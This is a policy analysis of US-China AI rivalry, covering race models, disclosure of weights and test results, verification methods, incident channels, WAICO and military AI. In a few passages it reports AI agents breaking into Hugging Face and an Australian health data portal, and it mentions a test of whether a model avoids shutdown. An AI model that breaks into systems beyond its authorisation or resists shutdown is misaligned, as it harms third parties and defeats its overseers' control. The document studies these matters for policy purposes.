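Coe and Vaynman chose these cases to test their theory. The arms races involved account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that doesn't mean the trade-off caused that share. AI is also likely to be a harder case than missiles. The same chips can train a medical model or a hacking one, whereas a warship is large and doesn't resemble anything civilian. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) also describe states' reluctance to give up a technology's civilian uses to limit its military ones.

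### Weights

Publishing a model's weights gives a rival the model's capability as well as information about it. Suppose the weaker team in the second example used the leader's weights to raise its capability from 0.6 to 1.5. The gap would shrink from 1.2 to 0.3, and the risk with open information would rise from 0% to 70%.

The effect of disclosure therefore depends heavily on who publishes. An American laboratory that released its strongest weights would narrow the gap in this way. A Chinese laboratory that releases a model three months behind gives the leading American laboratories little they don't already have, and it lets American officials test the model. That should slightly reassure those officials, unless the model is better than they expected, as DeepSeek-R1 was in 2025.

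Published weights are also useless as a reward for good behaviour. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries as long as the follower stays away from a dangerous technology. The bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between them, and only if the leader can stop sharing, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

### Test results

Capability scores are the closest real-world equivalent of the information in the race models. They should reduce the pressure to cut corners if they show a wide gap, but could increase it if they show a near tie and the race is decisive enough.

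Nobody knows how much lasting advantage a lead in AI would bring. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly grow into a large one, and officials would have reason to keep results secret when they show a close race. Openness is safer if rivals can keep catching up within months, because a lead is then worth less. For now, the short lags between public models suggest that they can, though the gap between unreleased models may be larger.

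Secrecy about unreleased models probably matters more than secrecy about released ones. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Publishing scores for released models does little to solve this problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that states should exchange updates on internal capabilities, along with the locations of major data centres.

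An overall test score gives a rival little help in attacking a country, as long as the testers keep the working exploits secret. But a list of data centres could help a rival choose targets, and some proposals for restraining the United States and China rely on each country's threat to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres. The largest sites are hard to hide anyway, so a country would reveal more by listing its small or disguised ones.

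### Safety methods and incidents

The case for disclosure between the two countries is strongest for methods that make AI systems safer without slowing their development. In both race models, teams take risks because safety slows them down, and such a method would remove that reason. A country that shared one would also protect itself, since it would suffer from a rival's disaster too.

Sharing safety techniques with a rival doesn't always lower risk. A technique that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army. A full description of a model's filters could help people get around them. Sharing may also have little benefit if the lagging rival would have held back from using a risky technology anyway. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging rival that isn't very capable doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the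 leader.

If an American laboratory's agent escaped and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick incident report could prevent that mistake, and it would need to cover only which systems were affected and how to stop the agent, not how the model works. A government could abuse such a channel by passing off a real attack as an accident, and an early report might reveal a flaw before anyone had repaired it. Both risks seem smaller than the risk of silence during a crisis. The two governments discussed an emergency channel in September 2026, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

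### Regulatory thresholds

A rival can learn from a published threshold what the rule is, but not how good anyone's models are. Publishing a threshold therefore avoids the risk of publishing test results, which can reveal a near tie. Washington can read the size and compute limits in the Ministry of Commerce's draft, but Beijing can't see which American models are covered, so it may mistake a delay for a pause or a pause for a delay.

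Disclosing thresholds based on dangerous abilities requires more care than disclosing those based on model size or compute. If a government announced exactly which kinds of attack would trigger a review, it might reveal which ones it couldn't yet defend against. A threshold is also weak evidence of restraint unless the other side can check that developers comply with it.

### Checking an agreement while revealing little

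Factory sensors in the 1980s could tell missile types apart while revealing almost nothing else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they did this by detecting the neutrons the missiles gave off, and argues that AI has nothing comparable. Researchers can't yet read a model's weights well enough to prove to everyone's satisfaction that the model is harmless.

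Most proposals check the chips or the calculation instead. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a chip, which can then certify which program ran without revealing the data. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the secret numbers in it. Either could, in principle, let a country prove that it had run an agreed test on a model while keeping the weights secret.

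The table draws mainly on *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

| Method | What supports it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding undeclared data centres | One analysis indicates that detection is possible at the scale of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips | Evidence on smaller sites and on deliberate concealment |
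| Confidential computing | It exists and may suit AI agreements well | Hardware that both rivals would trust |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Rapid progress | As of early 2025, an affordable cost in computing power, and a way to hide the model's architecture |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Strong precedent, and useful for many kinds of claim | Protection for people who inform on their own government |
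| An AI evaluator that both sides trust | Only the idea so far | The evaluator itself |

A hidden site just below the 10,000-chip figure could still complete a large training run. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, the site would reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days. Checking how people use a finished model is harder still, because inspectors would have to know about every running copy. One suggestion is to secure the weights so well that they can't leave a data centre, then watch that building closely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check limits on research, which could need far fewer chips than a large training run.

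People could also do the checking. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories to test whether a model in training has crossed agreed thresholds. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but their rules give no outside evaluator a continuing place in a laboratory, according to an analysis in The Indian Express, *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. An evaluator from the rival country would learn too much. A neutral one who reported only whether the model had passed would be safer, if both sides believed the evaluator was not a spy. That is a reasonable worry, since the CIA reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

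There is no public record of the United States and China trying any of these technical methods on each other. *How to Catch a GPU* also leaves open how each country would check the other's domestic enforcement and what should happen after it detected a violation.

Verification may also become harder the longer an agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both countries keep acquiring chips. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of cheating to catch up with the paused leader. After two years it would need less than six, so the leader would have less time to respond and would have to pay for closer monitoring. In this example, an agreement remains worthwhile for 18.9 months, or 25.5 if both sides also carry out verified safety research. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months.

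These numbers come from an invented scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan also counts only the resources used for monitoring. If inspections also expose military weaknesses, as Coe and Vaynman expect, an agreement would probably fail sooner or never begin.

### Many companies and public weights

The race models fit AI badly in several ways. They have a single prize and a finish line, while AI companies keep releasing new systems and selling the old ones. In the basic versions, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause one too, because each side then benefits less from its own caution.

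Governments also don't build most of these models. A leading American laboratory's closest competitor is often another American one, so its managers may cut corners however much the US government knows about China. With five teams instead of two in the earlier example, the average risk is 60% if no team knows anything and about 67% in each of the other cases. The number of competitors then matters much more than what they know. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar finding that dividing an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

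A deal between governments would therefore have to bind companies as well. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the voluntary accord between Trump and six American companies covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it gives China no way to check what the companies do.

Coe and Vaynman's theory has a different weakness when applied to AI, because it assumes that inspectors with enough access could always catch cheating and that the only obstacle to inspection is what else they would see. That was roughly true of missiles, but a model's weights fit on a hard drive, and no amount of access to known sites would prove that nobody had copied them.

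Published weights are the hardest case for all of these models, because they give capabilities to people outside both governments and the competing companies. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) points out that when attackers and defenders use the same released model, the developer's decision to release it determines what both can do. The race models instead treat each side's capability as given. Commey's model of withholding includes outsiders, but it covers a single developer's decision and leaves out the race between states.

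## What the two governments have agreed and where secrecy gets in the way

The United States and China have agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to warn each other of serious accidents. They announced this in summit statements, and no signed agreement between them on AI is publicly known.

The two governments held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of the technology, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting, but neither offered the other a way to check that it was complying.

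### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit describes a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". What the two men agreed on AI is less certain. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, write in The Wire China that both sides showed interest in "guardrails" and agreed to further talks between officials. American media reported, without official confirmation, that the planned topics were unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Relations were poor at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI.

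The two governments agreed on more in September. Their trade negotiators met in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23. They set up an AI dialogue under Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, held its first session and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to China's Ministry of Commerce in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue and the channel at their Washington summit that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical, but the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence. Beijing said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

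The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* says the Chinese statement about it gave few details.

The presidents met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and said the technology must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". This claim needs a better source, because BigGo is a news aggregator and its report is hard to reconcile with the more cautious Chinese account. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on November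 27. Neither government seems to have announced an outcome by early December.

| Date | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons use | Announced in writing by both governments |
| May 2026 | Talks on AI "guardrails" | Reported by the media |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue | Announced by both; first session held |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Announced by both; not working by mid-November |
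| September 2026 | Memorandum on military crises | Both agreed to sign it; still under negotiation in November |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Reported by an aggregator |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | Described by Bessent on television; in no written statement |

Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, but the new dialogue is part of the trade negotiations. Bessent and He are senior enough to get decisions made, and they meet often. But they also negotiate tariffs and coal sales, and neither of their offices tests AI models.

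### Starting with models anyone can download

Loke and Casper propose that the two countries begin with open-weight models, which either side can inspect without relying on the other. Both governments have endorsed open models, and both would suffer if someone used such a model to cause a disaster. Each has also begun to study the risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more carefully, and a Chinese think tank linked to the government has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. On the American side, CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models.

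The first step would be a working group of technical and policy experts, advised by the leading developers in each country. It could later write shared standards for high-risk open models and perhaps agree on red lines for closed ones.

Allies have set a precedent for joint testing. When the American and British AI safety institutes signed a partnership in April 2024, they planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. By the end of that year, they were jointly testing unreleased American models.

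Since each government can already test the other's published models alone, a joint test would mainly help them agree on what the results mean. They would have to settle several things beforehand:

- the exact file, identified by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file;
- the tools and computing budget the model gets, and how many attempts;
- the tasks and the scoring;
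- whether the testers remove the safeguards or train the model further;
- what each side may publish.

The number of attempts matters more than it might seem. Suppose each side gives the same model 40 attempts at a task, and it succeeds 20 times in the American test and 12 times in the Chinese one. The success rates are 50% and 30%, but the standard error of the difference is about

√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 40) ≈ 0.11,

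or 11 percentage points. The gap of 20 points is less than twice that, so it could be luck. With 200 attempts each, the standard error falls to about 5 points, and the same gap would almost certainly mean that the two sides had set up the test differently. Rivals need the larger number, because officials who already suspect each other may take an accidental difference for cheating.

Hacking would be an awkward subject for the first test. The test questions can reveal which software flaws an agency knows about, and American export law may require a licence to send unpublished attack software to a Chinese agency. China's draft export controls would restrict tools for finding software flaws. A test of whether a model tries to avoid being shut down, like the one Concordia AI ran on a DeepSeek model, would reveal far less.

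The proposal's main weakness is timing. A joint test with China could influence a release only if it took place before the weights were public, so it would need a gap before publication like the one in which the British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3. The developer would also have to be willing to wait for the result, or a government would need the power to make it wait. Until the weights were published, the testers would depend on the developer for access, as they do with a closed model.

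Loke and Casper also say that researchers can check open models for compliance with standards. They can do this for standards on how a model behaves, but much less so for standards on how the developer trained it. Each side may also be tempted to use the standards against the other. If American officials proposed a limit that only Chinese models exceeded, Beijing would have good reason to see it as a trade barrier. Loke and Casper recognise this danger, but a working group alone wouldn't remove it. Testing at least one leading open model from each country under the same rules would help a little.

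### What an incident notice would contain

The White House announcement of the incident channel gives no starting date for the channel, doesn't define an incident and doesn't specify what information the two sides will share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff the channel on each side.

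VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives some possible triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Chan's test is narrower and would produce fewer false alarms, but a government applying it might wait until the damage was clear. Triolo's test is better for stopping a runaway agent because officials could send a warning as soon as they discovered the break-in.

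The first notice of a break-in could be short, giving the time, the network addresses the agent was using, what it had reached, whether the laboratory had stopped it, and the name of an engineer on call. A second message could explain the cause.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran partly on an internal research model, so even a short early warning about a similar escape could reveal to Beijing that an unreleased American model existed and roughly what it could do. A company might also fear that its report would leak. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. They could limit the risk by leaving the model's name out of a notice and agreeing not to use the notice as evidence in a sanctions case.

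But a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Triolo says both countries would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. China is better prepared in one respect. Since November 2025, its cybersecurity rules have given most network operators four hours to report a serious incident, though the rules weren't written for AI agents that attack someone else's network. In the United States, the California and New York laws give companies days to report most critical AI incidents, and the federal FRONTIER Act hasn't passed.

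Australia's experience shows how slow an informal reporting system can be. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If a close American ally had to wait three months to find out, a diplomatic channel to Beijing would be of little use unless companies reported incidents faster.

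### The organisation in Shanghai

China has also built an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the United States has not joined. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Twenty-nine countries became founding members. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, and Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan are also founding members. Seven more countries signed on July 31, according to Fudan University (2026): Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania.

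WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, reports that its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, to "extensive consultation" and to making AI safe, fair and beneficial. These broad aims do not oblige members to share model weights, test results or incident reports, or give WAICO the power to inspect laboratories. The agreement's other articles or later decisions could still impose more specific duties. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* notes that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

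Readers shouldn't have to rely on official summaries of the agreement for long, because Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them.

PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese commentary that contrasts WAICO's open-source approach with American export controls. Countries can download Kimi K3 without joining WAICO, but the Ministry of Commerce has promised members easier technology exports. WAICO's most practical benefit may therefore be privileged access to technology that China doesn't publish, even though China presents the organisation as a champion of openness.

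### What American allies get

The United States offers its partners products and supply agreements instead of membership in a general AI organisation. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, data centres, models and security. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States signed an AI supply chain accord with nine partners. Buyers get technology that may be better than the Chinese alternative, but they normally can't keep a copy of a closed model.

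Britain also gets to test some models early. The published terms of the federal review are unclear on whether an American company needs permission to give Britain this access. The June executive order is unclear on whether a foreign government can be one of the "trusted partners" that get a model early, and the framework is secret.

In November, more than three months after officials completed the framework, the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Evidently, either the framework doesn't prevent all sharing with Britain or officials made an exception. In October the institute also examined Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reportedly limited to approved American organisations. If so, the British probably had a separate arrangement.

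It is still unclear whether the companies had to ask first, and whether Japan or Australia would get the same answer. The June export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered all foreign nationals, so British government testers apparently had no exemption. An ally planning its own testing institute would want to know whether Washington could cut off access during an evaluation. Publishing the rule on foreign governments would answer that without revealing any test questions.

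### Weapons

Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This agreement covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but has a weaker basis. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account says AI should stay under human control but names no limits on weapons. It isn't clear what "involved" means. It could mean that a commander approves a whole operation once and lets software choose hundreds of targets, or that a commander has to confirm every strike.

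The United States has published more about its own rules. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

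No comparable directive for China's armed forces is known to be public. China has instead published diplomatic papers on what countries should ban. In 2022 it proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, with five characteristics:

- they are lethal;
- they act without human intervention throughout the task;
- nobody can stop them once they start;
- they kill indiscriminately;
- they can learn and develop in ways people don't expect.

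This ban would apparently not cover a weapon that operators could switch off, no matter how freely it selected its targets. The paper shows what China would support in negotiations but not what a Chinese officer must do before using a drone.

Both governments have become less willing to sign international declarations on military AI. They endorsed a call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, the United States endorsed a more detailed document and China did not. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not. The principles weren't legally binding, and countries were expected to share information about their oversight of military AI only where this was consistent with national security. The need to protect classified information therefore gave neither government much reason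 to refuse. A dislike of international rules better explains the American decision. VOA quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

China still supports some international rules in principle. It recently issued a joint statement with the Netherlands backing multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي*.

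Secrecy becomes a much greater obstacle once a government wants to check a promise. Whether a drone waits for human approval depends on its software, so an inspector would have to see the software that chooses targets, and probably the records of how it performed. An enemy could use that information to hide from the drone or fool it. Even a full inspection would only show how the drone worked that day, because an update can change the software overnight. Another obstacle is that speed is one of the main attractions of military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. A rule requiring human approval would take away some of that advantage.

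The two militaries can reduce some risks without showing each other any software. For example, they could agree on how their uncrewed aircraft should behave near the other side's ships, and each side could watch whether the other complied. They already discuss dangerous encounters in general. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to discuss crisis communications, and that a maritime working group met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20.

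### Secrecy and distrust

Trust seems to matter more to cooperation between countries than whether a model is open. No joint US-Chinese test of a model whose weights are public is publicly known, although either side could download one today. American companies, however, have let British officials examine closed models before release. The comparison is imperfect, because Britain also has a well-funded institute that the companies find useful.

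| Failure or delay | Role of secrecy | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No known joint test of open models | Small, since the weights are public | Distrust, and fear that standards would favour one side |
| Incident channel slow to start | Some, since a notice could reveal an unreleased model | No agreed definition, and weak reporting rules for American companies |
| Military crisis memorandum unsigned | No clear evidence | Reported disagreement within the US administration |
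| Neither country signed the 2026 declaration on military AI | Small, since it protected national security information | American opposition to international rules; China's reasons are less clear |
| No way to check promises about autonomous weapons | Large | The military value of speed, and software that is easy to change |
| US refusal to share frontier technology | Secrecy is the policy itself | The wish to stay ahead |

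Trump was frank about refusing to share. After the September summit, he said the United States was leading by at least a year and added, "I'm not looking to open it up." In this case, secrecy follows from distrust and competition. Trump's claim about the size of the lead is doubtful, since CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. His confidence may still make talks easier, and Chan told AFP that it gives the president more room to approve them.

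Chip controls have caused more open conflict than secrecy has. The Commerce Department announced its new limits on overseas data centres on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and two Chinese ministries objected. On December 4 a Chinese spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). The presidents still met, and both spoke warmly about relations, so the dispute hasn't stopped the talks. It probably limits what they can achieve, because China has little reason to reveal its laboratories' progress to a government trying to slow them down. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, thinks the modest September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

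American politics could also affect the negotiations. Some Democrats in Congress want much stricter control of AI laboratories. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development. A pause would give the two countries far more to negotiate about, but Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027 unless they extend it. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, a new tariff dispute could interrupt it while officials are deciding who should answer an emergency call.
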